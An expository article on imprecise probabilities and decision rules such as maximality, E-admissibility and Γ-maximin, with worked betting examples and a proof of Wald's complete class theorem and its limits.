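# Complete class, Dutch-book and dominance arguments against imprecise decision rules

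## What are imprecise probabilities, and how do they guide choice?

Imprecise probabilities model how likely a person takes things to be, using a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use versions of the model, mostly where evidence is thin or conflicting. Under Bayesianism, the orthodox alternative, a rational person has one probability function and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. With a set of functions, there may be no such option, because different options can have the highest expected utility under different functions. Theorists have therefore proposed several rules for choosing with a set, including maximality, which is equivalent to the orthodox rule when the set contains only one function.

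Critics use theorems to argue against the parts of maximality that go beyond that case. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem connects options that no other option dominates with options that maximize expected utility for some probability function. Dutch book arguments concern bets that a person would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Other arguments concern sequences of choices that leave a person worse off than another available sequence would have.

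### States, options and the credal set

A state is one way in which the matters relevant to a decision might turn out, and exactly one state is the true one. An option is something that the person can choose. A list of utilities describes it, one number per state, where utility measures how good the result would be for the person. The utilities here are exact, and the choice itself does not affect which state is true, so all the imprecision lies in the probabilities. If p is a probability function, f an option and s₁ to sₙ the states, the expected utility of f under p is

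EU(f, p) = p(s₁) × f(s₁) + … + p(sₙ) × f(sₙ).

A person's credal set is the set of probability functions that represents their beliefs. If the set has exactly one member, the person has precise probabilities. If it has more, whatever holds on every function holds of the person, and where the functions disagree there may be no fact about what the person believes. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates this with a long-range forecast of snow in London. Someone might give snow on a certain New Year's Day a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and snow on Midsummer's Day a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. Every function makes snow more likely on New Year's Day, so the person thinks it is more likely then, but they have no exact probability for it.

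One reason a rational person might be in such a state is that they have little evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that a person knows is fair, and has seen land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that they have never seen tossed. A precise Bayesian will typically give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, though for very different reasons. A credal set can distinguish the cases, because every function in it assigns 0.5 to heads for the first coin, while the values for the second range from 0 to 1. Precise Bayesians reply, correctly, that their model also marks the difference, since one more toss would barely move the first 0.5 but would move the second much more. However, this does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin.

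Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem of 1961 concerns preferences of that kind. An urn holds ninety marbles, thirty red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single probability function produces both. Some economists attribute the pattern to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Defenders of imprecision see it as a sensible response to not knowing the proportion.

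Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving lives may raise or lower the future population, a larger population may be good or bad on balance, and it is unclear how to weigh the considerations on each side. Mogensen argues that a single exact probability would understate our uncertainty. The philosopher James Joyce goes further, holding that rationality requires imprecision whenever the evidence does not justify anything sharper. Others hold only that rationality permits it.

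Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* separates indeterminacy, where a person has no preference between two bets but does not regard them as equivalent, from incompleteness, where the person cannot work out or report a probability exactly enough. A Bayesian can accept incompleteness, because there is still a right probability, which the person has trouble finding. The dispute over imprecise probabilities is about indeterminacy, where no such probability exists.

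### Four rules

Let P be the credal set and A the menu, that is, the set of available options.

Maximality permits an option unless some other available option has higher expected utility on every function in the credal set:

Max(A) = {f in A : no g in A has EU(g, p) > EU(f, p) for every p in P}.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, traces the name "maximal" to the economist Amartya Sen, who used it in 1970 in work on social choice. The statistician Peter Walley adopted it in 1991 for choice with imprecise probabilities. Levi says that Walley endorses the rule, while Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, say only that he appears to endorse it. Levi had already described the idea in 1980 under another name.

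E-admissibility, where the E stands for "expectation", permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the credal set:

Eadm(A) = {f in A : for some p in P, EU(f, p) ≥ EU(g, p) for every g in A}.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974. Schervish and colleagues find a precursor in L. J. Savage's discussion of group decisions, and Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, cites the statistician I. J. Good alongside Levi. Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits: if f is best on some function p, then no alternative beats it on p, so none beats it on every function. Maximality can also permit options that E-admissibility rules out.

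Maximin expected utility, also called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the credal set and picks the option with the highest score:

choose f to maximize min over p in P of EU(f, p).

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin recommended a version of Γ-maximin in 1982. This rule ranks options by their lowest expected value across the set of probability functions. It gives the common preferences in Ellsberg's problem, which are for betting on red over blue and on "not red" over "not blue". If a winning bet pays 1, the bet on red is worth 1/3 on every function, while the bet on blue can be worth as little as 0. The bet on "not red" is worth 2/3 on every function, while the bet on "not blue" can be worth as little as 1/3.

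Minimax regret looks at shortfalls. For each function in the set, take the expected utility of the best available option and subtract that of f. The rule picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest:

choose f to minimize max over p in P of [max over g in A of EU(g, p) − EU(f, p)].

Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* takes the idea of regret from much older rules for choice under complete ignorance and adapts it to credal sets.

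### The rules on one problem

Suppose an event X has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the credal set contains a probability function for every value in that range. A person may bet on X, bet against X, or take a sure payment of 0.45. A winning bet yields 1 and a losing bet yields 0.

| Option | If X | If not X | EU at p(X) = 0.4 | EU at 0.5 | EU at 0.6 | Lowest EU | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
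| Bet on X | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Maximality permits all three options because none has a higher expected value than another across the whole range of probabilities. The bet on X is better than the payment when p(X) is 0.6 and worse when p(X) is 0.4, and the reverse is true of the bet against X. The bet on X is better than the bet against X when p(X) is above 0.5 and worse when it is below 0.5.

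E-admissibility permits the two bets and rejects the payment. The payment would be best only if 0.45 were at least as large as both p(X) and 1 − p(X). Then p(X) would have to be both at most 0.45 and at least 0.55, which is impossible.

Maximin selects the payment because it is worth 0.45, while each bet is worth only 0.40 at its worst. Minimax regret also selects the payment, because the payment's largest shortfall from the best option is smaller than either bet's. When p(X) is 0.4, the bet against X is worth 0.60, and the bet on X is worth 0.20 less. By symmetry, the bet against X falls short by the same amount when p(X) is 0.6. The payment never falls short by more than 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

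Maximin and minimax regret disagree once the bet against X is removed from the menu. Maximin still takes the payment. Minimax regret switches to the bet on X, because that bet's expected value now falls short of the better option's by at most 0.05, when p(X) is 0.4, whereas the payment's falls short by 0.15 when p(X) is 0.6. Its choice between these two options thus depends on whether a third is available, even though it never picks the third. Bradley notes the same behaviour in a similar trio of bets. E-admissibility now permits the payment, because it is the better of the two remaining options whenever p(X) is below 0.45.

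When all three options are available, any payment strictly between 0.4 and 0.5 gives the same verdicts as 0.45. Below 0.4 all four rules reject the payment, and above 0.6 all four choose it alone. From 0.5 to 0.6 E-admissibility permits it alongside the bets. Schervish and colleagues use a wider range of probabilities, 0.25 to 0.75, with a payment of 0.4, and find the same three-way split between maximality, E-admissibility and maximin.

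### Permitting several options and picking one

Maximality and E-admissibility often permit several options, though the person must choose exactly one. Bradley distinguishes a strong reading of this permission, on which the permitted options are all equally good and all best, from a weak reading, on which the rule merely doesn't exclude them. For example, a vegetarian who rules out every meat dish on a menu has not thereby judged the remaining dishes equally tasty. Bradley interprets maximality in the weak sense, as a necessary condition on reasonable choice that may well not be sufficient.

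The strong reading fits these rules badly in any case, as a small improvement to one option shows. If we add 0.01 to the bet on X in both states, its expected utility runs from 0.41 to 0.61. But the bet against X is still worth 0.60 when p(X) is 0.4, so maximality and E-admissibility still permit both bets. Someone with a precise probability of 0.5 for X would have been indifferent between the original bets and would now prefer the bet on X. For the person with the credal set, the original bets were incomparable rather than equally good, and they remain incomparable after the improvement.

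A person can add a second criterion to narrow the choice to one option. Levi permits, but does not require, choosing the E-admissible option with the highest minimum expected utility. In the three-option problem, the two bets tie at 0.40, and the payment is excluded despite its higher minimum because it is not E-admissible. Walley allows the same test among the maximal options, where it selects the payment. For Levi, such a criterion expresses the person's values and adds nothing to their beliefs. Someone who bets on X has not thereby judged X more likely than not, and may bet against it next time.

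### Two kinds of dominance

Much of the later dispute involves two relations that are both called dominance. One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, whatever the probabilities of the states. One option dominates another across the credal set if it has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set, so this relation depends on which functions the set contains.

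If the sure payment is cut to 0.3, the bet on X dominates it across the credal set, because the bet has an expected value of at least 0.4 on every function. Maximality therefore forbids taking the payment. But the bet does not statewise dominate the payment, because if X does not occur, the bet yields nothing and a person who took the payment is 0.3 better off, even though they chose badly by their own probabilities.

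Troffaes gives a richer example, with six options that depend on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximality rejects two of the options, although none of the six statewise dominates another. One of the rejected options yields 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, while a different option yields 2.35 for certain. The rejected option does better on tails, but its expected utility is at most 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 3 = 2.3, which it reaches when heads is least likely.

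The gap between the two relations narrows as the credal set grows. Suppose the set contains every probability function. Then for each state, it includes a function that gives that state probability 1, and an option's expected utility on that function is its utility in that state. So one option can dominate another across this set only if it is better in every state.

Conversely, an option that statewise dominates another usually also dominates it across the credal set, but not when some function in the set gives zero probability to every state in which the better option is better. In Bradley's example, a coin's bias might be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads statewise dominates a bet that pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. But both bets are worth nothing if the coin is certain to land tails, and £1 if it is certain to land heads. Maximality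 as defined above would therefore permit the ten-heads bet. Walley's version also rejects statewise dominated options, and Troffaes removes them before applying any rule. The exception doesn't arise in the problem of event X, because every function gives both states positive probability.

Dominance across the credal set also requires a single alternative to be better on every function. In the example of the payment of 0.45, at least one of the bets has higher expected utility than the payment whatever the value of p(X). But only the bet on X beats the payment at the top of the range, and only the bet against X beats it at the bottom, so neither bet dominates the payment across the credal set. Bradley observes that E-admissibility and maximality differ essentially in the order of "for every function" and "there is an alternative". E-admissibility rejects an option if, for each function, some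 alternative beats it, while maximality rejects it only if a single alternative beats it on every function.

There are three distinct objections to an option. One is that no probability function in the set makes it best, another is that some alternative has higher expected utility on every function in the set, and the third is that some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The first objection applies to the 0.45 payment, but the other two do not, at least when the person must choose one of the three options outright and cannot use a lottery to choose between the bets.

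## Why is precise expected utility maximization a special case of maximality?

If a person's credal set has only one member, maximality permits exactly the options that maximize expected utility. The rule excludes f when some available g has higher expected utility on every function in the set. If p is the only function, "on every function" just means "on p", so maximality permits f exactly when

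EU(f, p) ≥ EU(g, p) for every g in A,

and that is what it means for f to maximize expected utility. Each probability function therefore has its own maximality rule, which is ordinary expected utility maximization with that function.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) defines maximality using a set of expectation functions. An option f is maximal if, for every alternative g, at least one function in the set assigns f an expected utility at least as high as g's. If the set contains only one function, f must have at least as high an expected utility as every alternative, which is precise expected utility maximization.

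Walley's version of maximality is a small exception. It rules out a statewise dominated option even when that option ties for the highest expected utility, which can happen if p gives some state zero probability.

Having precise expected utility maximization as a special case is little reason by itself to favor maximality, because the other three rules have the same special case. With only one probability function, an option's lowest expected utility is its only expected utility, and its shortfall is smallest when its expected utility is highest. E-admissibility reduces to expected utility maximization even more directly.

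Bradley calls an option maximal if nothing is preferred to it, and optimal if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Either term could describe what a maximizer chooses, and for a precise person both apply to the same options. But if p(X) could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the menu has a bet on X and a bet against X, both bets are maximal and neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other on every probability function.

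### An improvement that no single probability can explain

Some maximality rules are not precise rules. To prove this, take a credal set in which p(X) ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Let A be the bet on X, B the bet against X, and A+ the same bet as A with 0.05 added to the payoff in both states.

| Option | If X | If not X | EU at p(X) = 0.4 | EU at 0.5 | EU at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
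| B | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A+ | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

As with the smaller improvement of 0.01, maximality permits either option in a choice between A and B, and in a choice between A+ and B. But in a choice between A and A+, it permits only A+, which is better by 0.05 on every function.

No single probability function produces the same permissions. A function that gives X probability r would have to make A and B equally good, so r = 1 − r, and r is 0.5. It would also have to make A+ and B equally good, so r + 0.05 = 1 − r, and r is 0.475. Changing the utilities wouldn't help. Any rule that gives each option a fixed score and permits the options with the highest score would have to score A the same as B, and B the same as A+, while scoring A+ above A, which is impossible.

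Maximality still permits B for any improvement to A up to 0.2, not just 0.05, because B's expected utility exceeds that of the unimproved A by 0.2 when p(X) is 0.4. If p(X) ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, the limit would be 0.02.

The same thing happens with every credal set that has more than one member. Two different probability functions must disagree about the probability of some state. If the first gives it 0.3 and the second 0.5, a bet that pays 1 in that state is worse than a sure payment of 0.4 on the first function and better on the second. Improving the bet by 0.05 changes neither comparison. The same argument works for any two different probabilities, with a payment between them and a small enough improvement. So no credal set with two or more members yields the permissions of a precise maximizer.

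### Incomplete preference

The person in this example finds A and B incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of having no strict preference between two options. A person is indifferent if they like each option at least as much as the other, and has a preferential gap if they like neither at least as much as the other. Preferences are complete if they contain no gaps.

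The essay distinguishes indifference from a gap by making a similar small improvement to one option. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh, so they were indifferent before. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be no closer to a decision when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case they have a gap.

A person with a credal set can be indifferent between some options and have a gap between others. They are indifferent between two options that have equal expected utility on every probability function in the set, such as bets on heads and on tails with a coin they know to be fair. Any improvement to one of these options, however small, makes them prefer it. They have a gap between A and B because A has higher expected utility on some of the functions and B on others.

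The owner of the egg and the album may only be saving effort, since a precise maximizer might sensibly toss a coin whenever two things are hard to compare. That could well explain many everyday cases, but it doesn't explain A and B, where the arithmetic takes a few seconds and the gap remains when it is done.

Another reply is that preferences are dispositions to choose, so a person who has to choose something reveals a complete ranking. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok 2006) disputes this, arguing that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone. The argument relaxes the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition in economics. Under that axiom, if a person is willing to choose x when y is available, then they are also willing to choose x from any other menu that contains x and from which they are willing to choose y. Maximality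 violates the axiom because it permits A when the alternative is B, but permits B and not A from a menu of A, A+ and B.

Bradley discusses a related condition called "all-or-nothing", which requires new options to displace either all of the previously permitted options or none. Adding A+ to the menu violates this condition, because it displaces A but not B. Bradley doesn't count the violation as a flaw, because the condition makes sense only if the options can be judged on a single scale. Bradley borrows Sugden's example of two racing cars, one faster and the other more manoeuvrable. The faster car wins when the two race alone, and the more manoeuvrable one wins when there are other cars on the track.

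Incomplete preferences are not an eccentric idea, though a critic who thinks rationality requires a single scale will not accept them. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, point out that von Neumann, Morgenstern and Anscombe, who helped to found expected utility theory, thought it unrealistic to assume that a person can always compare two alternatives. Later theorists dropped the assumption and represented a rational person's preferences by a set of expected utilities. If the utilities are fixed, as they are here, restoring completeness reduces the credal set to one member.

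### Credal sets that give the same rankings

Different credal sets can produce the same pairwise rankings, and therefore the same maximality rule. Suppose a credal set contains only two probability functions, one that gives X a probability of 0.4 and one that gives it 0.6. The difference in expected utility between two bets on X is linear in p(X), so a bet that is better at both 0.4 and 0.6 is also better at every probability in between. Adding the functions in between therefore leaves the rankings unchanged.

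Whether the set includes its endpoints can affect which options maximality permits. A has higher expected utility than a sure payment of 0.4 whenever p(X) is above 0.4. If p(X) is above 0.4 on every function in the set, maximality forbids the payment. If the set also includes a function that gives X exactly 0.4, the two options tie on that function, and maximality permits the payment.

Cozman (2017), in *Evenly Convex Credal Sets*, shows that for finitely many states, two credal sets produce the same strict rankings exactly when they have the same evenly convex hull. The hull of a set consists of all the probability functions that satisfy every strict linear inequality, such as p(X) > 1/2, that the set's members all satisfy. Strict inequalities can also express a condition such as p(X) ≤ 2/3, which is equivalent to p(X) < c for every c above 2/3. The hull of a single function contains only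 that function, so no other credal set can reproduce a precise maximizer's rankings. This agrees with the argument from small improvements.

E-admissibility distinguishes some sets of probability functions that maximality treats alike. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that for any two different sets, whatever their shape, there is a finite menu from which E-admissibility permits different options. To test whether a set contains the function that gives X a probability of 0.5, their method produces a menu of two bets, A and B, and a sure payment of 0.5. All three have the same expected utility under that function, but under any other function one of the bets has a higher expected utility than the payment. E-admissibility therefore permits the payment if p(X) can take every value from 0.4 to 0.6, but not if it can only be 0.4 or 0.6. Maximality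 permits all three options in both cases.

The same can happen when both sets are convex, meaning that each contains every average of its members. Schervish and colleagues compare two convex sets for a problem with three states. The sets differ by one function, which gives the states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Including that function changes what E-admissibility permits from a menu of three options but never changes what maximality permits.

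### What the precise rules have in common

De Bock characterizes these rules by conditions on choice functions, without presupposing probabilities. The rules all meet a set of conditions that De Bock calls Archimedean. One is that adding the same gamble to every option leaves the choice unchanged. Another is that if v is better than u, the person would pay some positive price, perhaps a tiny one, to exchange u for v.

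Maximality rules are exactly the Archimedean choice functions that are also binary, meaning they permit an option from a menu if and only if they permit it in a pairwise choice against each of the other options. Expected utility maximization requires one more condition, mixing. As Seidenfeld and colleagues formulate it, anyone who would reject an option from a menu enlarged by all the lotteries over its members must also reject it from the original menu.

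A sure payment of 0.45 shows how the last two conditions conflict. Maximality permits the payment when the only alternative is A and when the only alternative is B, so a binary rule must permit it when both bets are available. But a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 on every function. The person would reject the payment if they could toss the coin, so mixing requires them to reject it even if they can't toss it. A precise maximizer never faces this conflict. On the only function in their set, the toss is worth the average of the two bets, so if the toss beats the payment, at least one of the bets does too.

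De Bock's conditions together imply completeness, though it isn't one of them. Someone who keeps the Archimedean conditions but denies completeness must therefore drop one of the others. Choosing maximality means dropping mixing, and choosing E-admissibility with more than one function means dropping the binary condition. Bradley considers mixing an odd requirement and asks why a choice from one menu should depend on whether an option would lose in a larger one.

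### The equivalence dilemma

Some critics argue from this inclusion that there is no reason to prefer maximality, whether or not the maximality rules are equivalent to the precise rules. If they aren't equivalent, some maximality rules do not amount to maximizing expected utility. The critics take the complete class theorem, according to which every undominated option maximizes expected utility for some probability function, to show that these extra rules are bad. If the two classes are equivalent, the critics say, a credal set is only a clumsier way of describing what precise maximizers do.

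The argument depends on what "equivalent" means. In the strictest sense, the two classes are equivalent if they contain the same choice functions, so that for every maximality rule some precise rule permits exactly the same options from every menu. We have seen that they don't, because any credal set with more than one member leaves gaps in preference that no single probability function can produce. So in this sense a credal set isn't just a clumsier description of a precise rule.

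It doesn't follow that the extra rules are bad. Dominance is a relation between things a person might do, not between choice functions, which specify what a person is permitted to do. If someone picks B over A+, their choice is best if p(X) is 0.4, and A+ does not statewise dominate it. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't show that someone with incomplete preferences has made a mistake.

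Critics can answer that a person picks a single option, not a pattern of permissions, so the question should be whether some precise maximizer could have picked that option too. A weaker kind of equivalence would then hold if every option that maximality permits from a menu maximized expected utility under some probability function, whether or not that function is in the credal set. A and B both pass this test when they are the only options. The payment of 0.45 fails it when both bets are also on the menu. Whether any permitted option fails once lotteries are available depends on the complete class theorem and related results.

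We could also compare whole policies, which specify what to choose at every point of a problem with several stages. Each choice in a policy may be best on some probability function without all of them being best on the same one. For example, choosing B over A+ is best only if p(X) is at most 0.475, and choosing A over B is best only if p(X) is at least 0.5, so no single function makes both choices best. Maximality permits each choice taken by itself, and theorems about sequential choice bear on whether someone who makes both loses anything.

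Defenders point out that nothing obliges the person to choose in this way. Someone who always picks as if p(X) were 0.5 never violates maximality with a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Critics reply that if good behaviour always looks like precise maximization, the credal set describes only the person's psychology. Even if good behaviour does always look like this, the person still has to settle on a policy, and knowing that some probability function will fit it afterwards does not tell them which function to use. *Choosing How to Choose* applies decision theories to strategies for picking as well as to individual picks, given how likely the person thinks they are to face various decisions. Some theories that accommodate attitudes to risk can recommend particular picks while forbidding the strategy of making them. According to the paper, the popular rules for imprecise probabilities never straightforwardly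 undermine themselves in this way.

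## What does the complete class theorem prove?

The complete class theorem proves that every admissible option is a Bayes option when there are finitely many states and finitely many options to mix. An option is admissible if no available option statewise dominates it, counting mixed options, which are lotteries with known chances over the other options. It is a Bayes option if it maximizes expected utility for some probability function. So someone who picks an option that is not a Bayes option could have picked another that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

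The lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) and *Statistical Inference* (Shaw, 2019) abbreviate the complete class theorem as "CCT". "Coherence Criteria Theorem" is not an established name.

### Wald's result

In the statistician Abraham Wald's theorem, the options are procedures for turning data into decisions. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, has a small example. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and a statistician who sees its colour has to say which urn it came from. The loss for a wrong answer is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2.

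A procedure specifies which colours lead to the answer "urn 1", so there are eight procedures without randomization. Each procedure has an expected loss for each urn. For example, a statistician who answers "urn 1" only for green will be wrong 30% of the time if the ball came from urn 1, for an expected loss of 3. If the ball came from urn 2, the statistician will be wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.2.

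| Colours that lead to "urn 1" | Expected loss if urn 1 | Expected loss if urn 2 | Best when the probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | up to about 0.15 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | about 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Blue, green | 1 | 3.6 | about 0.55 to 0.71 |
| All | 0 | 6 | about 0.71 or more |
| Red, green | 2 | 3.6 | never |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 | never |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 | never |
| Red, blue | 7 | 4.8 | never |

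The statistician can discard the last four procedures without any opinion about which urn is more likely, because "blue, green" dominates "red, green", and "green" dominates the other three. Each of the first four is best for some probability of urn 1.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the class of procedures that minimize expected loss for some probability distribution over the states. Under conditions that Wald described as weak, for every procedure outside this class there is one inside it whose expected loss is no higher in any state. Statisticians call such a class essentially complete. It is complete if, for every procedure outside it, there is one inside it that meets this condition and also has strictly lower expected loss in at least one state.

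Wald's early versions covered infinitely many states but required technical conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state one of these, which requires that the unknown quantity lie in a closed and bounded region, that the loss vary continuously with it, and that each prior probability distribution have only one best procedure. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the simpler case with finitely many distributions and decisions. The minimal complete class, which is the smallest complete class, consists of exactly the admissible procedures. Most philosophical arguments from the theorem rely on the finite case.

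### Why lotteries matter

Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the theorem with a problem that has two states. Three of the options are worth (1,10), (10,1) and (2,2), where the first number is the utility in state 1 and the second is the utility in state 2. If p is the probability of state 1, the expected utilities are

- (1,10): p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p
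- (10,1): 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p
- (2,2): 2.

Suppose three options have the values (1,10), (10,1) and (2,2) in states 1 and 2, and p is the probability of state 1. The first two both have an expected value of 5.5 when p is 0.5, and for any other p one of them has a higher expected value. The expected value of (2,2) is always 2, so no probability function makes it best. But neither of the other options dominates it, since (1,10) is worse in state 1 and (10,1) is worse in state 2.

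A fair coin toss between the other two options does dominate (2,2). In each state the toss gives an even chance of 1 or 10, so it is worth (5.5,5.5). Any lottery that gives (10,1) a chance between 1/9 and 8/9, and (1,10) the remaining chance, also dominates (2,2).

Similarly, neither bet in the earlier betting problem dominates the sure payment of 0.45, but choosing between the bets with a fair coin toss does.

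### The proof

The proof is geometric. Suppose there are n states and finitely many options, plus all the lotteries over them.

Each option is a point with n coordinates, one for its utility in each of the n states. In Demski's example, the points lie in a plane.

A lottery that gives f with chance λ and g with chance 1 − λ has utility λf(s) + (1 − λ)g(s) in each state s, so its point lies on the line segment between f and g. Let C be the set of all available points, lotteries included. C is convex because it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In Demski's example, C is a triangle with corners at the three options.

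**No available option is better than an admissible one in every state.** Let u be an admissible option, and let Q be the set of all points that are higher than u in every coordinate. Q is also convex. C and Q have no point in common, because a shared point would be an available option that dominates u.

**A hyperplane separates the two sets.** A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the corresponding flat surface in more. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, some hyperplane has C on one side and Q on the other, though either may touch it. In other words, there are numbers a₁ to aₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that

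a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c for every point x in C, and

a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ ≥ c for every point y in Q.

The list (a₁, …, aₙ) is the normal vector, which points at right angles to the hyperplane.

**The normal vector gives a probability function.** None of the numbers can be negative. If a₁ were, we could take a point in Q and raise its first coordinate, without leaving Q, until the sum fell below c. The numbers' total is positive, so dividing each number by it gives n non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is a probability function p. The weighted sum is now an expected utility, and c divided by the total is a new constant, k.

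**The option u maximizes expected utility under p.** Since u is in C, its expected utility under p is at most k. It is also at least k, because Q contains points as close to u as we like, all with expected utility at least k. So u's expected utility is exactly k, and no available option has a higher one. This completes the proof.

For example, if (6,6) replaces (2,2), the coordinates of the three options add up to 11, 11 and 12. No available point then has a total above 12, but every point higher than (6,6) in both coordinates does, so the line x₁ + x₂ = 12 separates the two sets. Its normal vector is (1,1), and dividing by 2 gives each state a probability of 0.5. With these probabilities, (6,6) has an expected value of 6 and the other two options have an expected value of 5.5.

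Since (6,6) is a corner of the triangle, other lines through it also separate the sets. If p is the probability of state 1, (6,6) is at least as good as (1,10) when 6 ≥ 10 − 9p, and at least as good as (10,1) when 6 ≥ 1 + 9p, so any p from 4/9 to 5/9 supports it. The theorem guarantees at least one supporting probability function, but there may be many.

### Why "if and only if" needs care

The proof above shows that every admissible option is a Bayes option. The converse, that every Bayes option is admissible, is false without a further condition. People often state the theorem as an equivalence between the two, and Demski's essay contains a version of this.

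A dominated option can tie for the highest expected utility if a probability function gives some state zero probability. For instance, on a menu of (1,1) and (1,0), both are Bayes options because they tie if state 1 is certain.

The problem disappears if the function gives every state positive probability, a condition Demski calls being non-dogmatic. If g dominates f, then g is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, which has positive probability, so g has the higher expected utility and f isn't best. An option that is best on such a function is therefore admissible. Demski also proves this separately, and the result is correct.

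With finitely many states and finitely many options to mix, an option is admissible if and only if it is best in expectation under some probability function that gives every state positive weight. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite the harder half, that every admissible option is best under some such function, as a known theorem. Proving it takes more than the separating hyperplane, which guarantees only that no weight is negative. Roughly, a set with finitely many corners has flat faces, so if the hyperplane through an admissible point gives some state zero weight, it can be tilted until every weight is positive.

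### When the set of options is curved

There may be no such room if the set has a curved edge. A commenter on Demski's post gives the example of forecasting the probability that a coin lands heads. A forecast of q has a loss of (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. A forecast of 0 has no loss on tails, and every other forecast has some, so nothing dominates it. But if the probability of heads is r, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is r. The forecast of 0 is therefore a Bayes option, as the theorem requires, but only for a probability function that assigns zero to heads.

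The problem arises because the range of forecasts is continuous. If the person could announce only multiples of 0.1, a forecast of 0 would be best whenever the probability of heads was at most 0.05. With multiples of 0.01, the limit would be 0.005, and it falls to zero as the permitted forecasts get closer together. Demski accepted the objection but thought that the equivalence might still hold for a finite set of actions, and the theorem that Duanmu and colleagues cite confirms this. Rougier states the equivalence with positive probabilities for any finite set of states, which is too strong if the set of options can be curved.

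One way to recover a link between admissible options and positive probabilities is to take limits. The forecasts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, ... approach 0, and each is best under a probability function that gives both states positive probability. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that, if there are finitely many states and the set is convex, closed and bounded, every admissible point is a limit of points that are each best under probabilities that are all positive. In *ABB theorems* (2025), Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina construct an infinite-dimensional set for which this fails.

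Another repair uses a sequence of tie-breakers. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the same mathematics to people instead of states. In terms of probabilities, it shows that an option is admissible exactly when it survives some finite series of tests. The first test keeps the options that are best on one probability function, and each later test keeps the survivors that are best on another. The last function must give every state positive probability. The option worth (1,0) survives a first test that gives state 2 no probability, but (1,1) then beats it on any function that gives state 2 positive probability. The forecast of 0 passes both tests, because a first function that gives heads no probability leaves it as the only survivor.

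Duanmu and colleagues instead allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If heads has an infinitesimal probability, 0 is the best ordinary forecast, because every other one is farther from that probability.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, an admissible option may not be a Bayes option. The standard example is estimating one unknown quantity from measurements with normally distributed errors, where the loss is the square of the estimate's error. Duanmu and Roy note that the average of the measurements is an admissible estimate, but no probability distribution makes it best.

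A Bayesian estimate combines the data with prior opinion. Suppose a single measurement x has error variance 1, and the prior distribution is normal with mean zero and variance K. The best estimate is then x × K/(K + 1), by the formula in the Washington notes. This is 0.9x when K is 9 and 0.99x when K is 99. The estimate gets closer to x as K grows but never reaches it. An even spread over the whole number line would give exactly x, but it is not a probability distribution.

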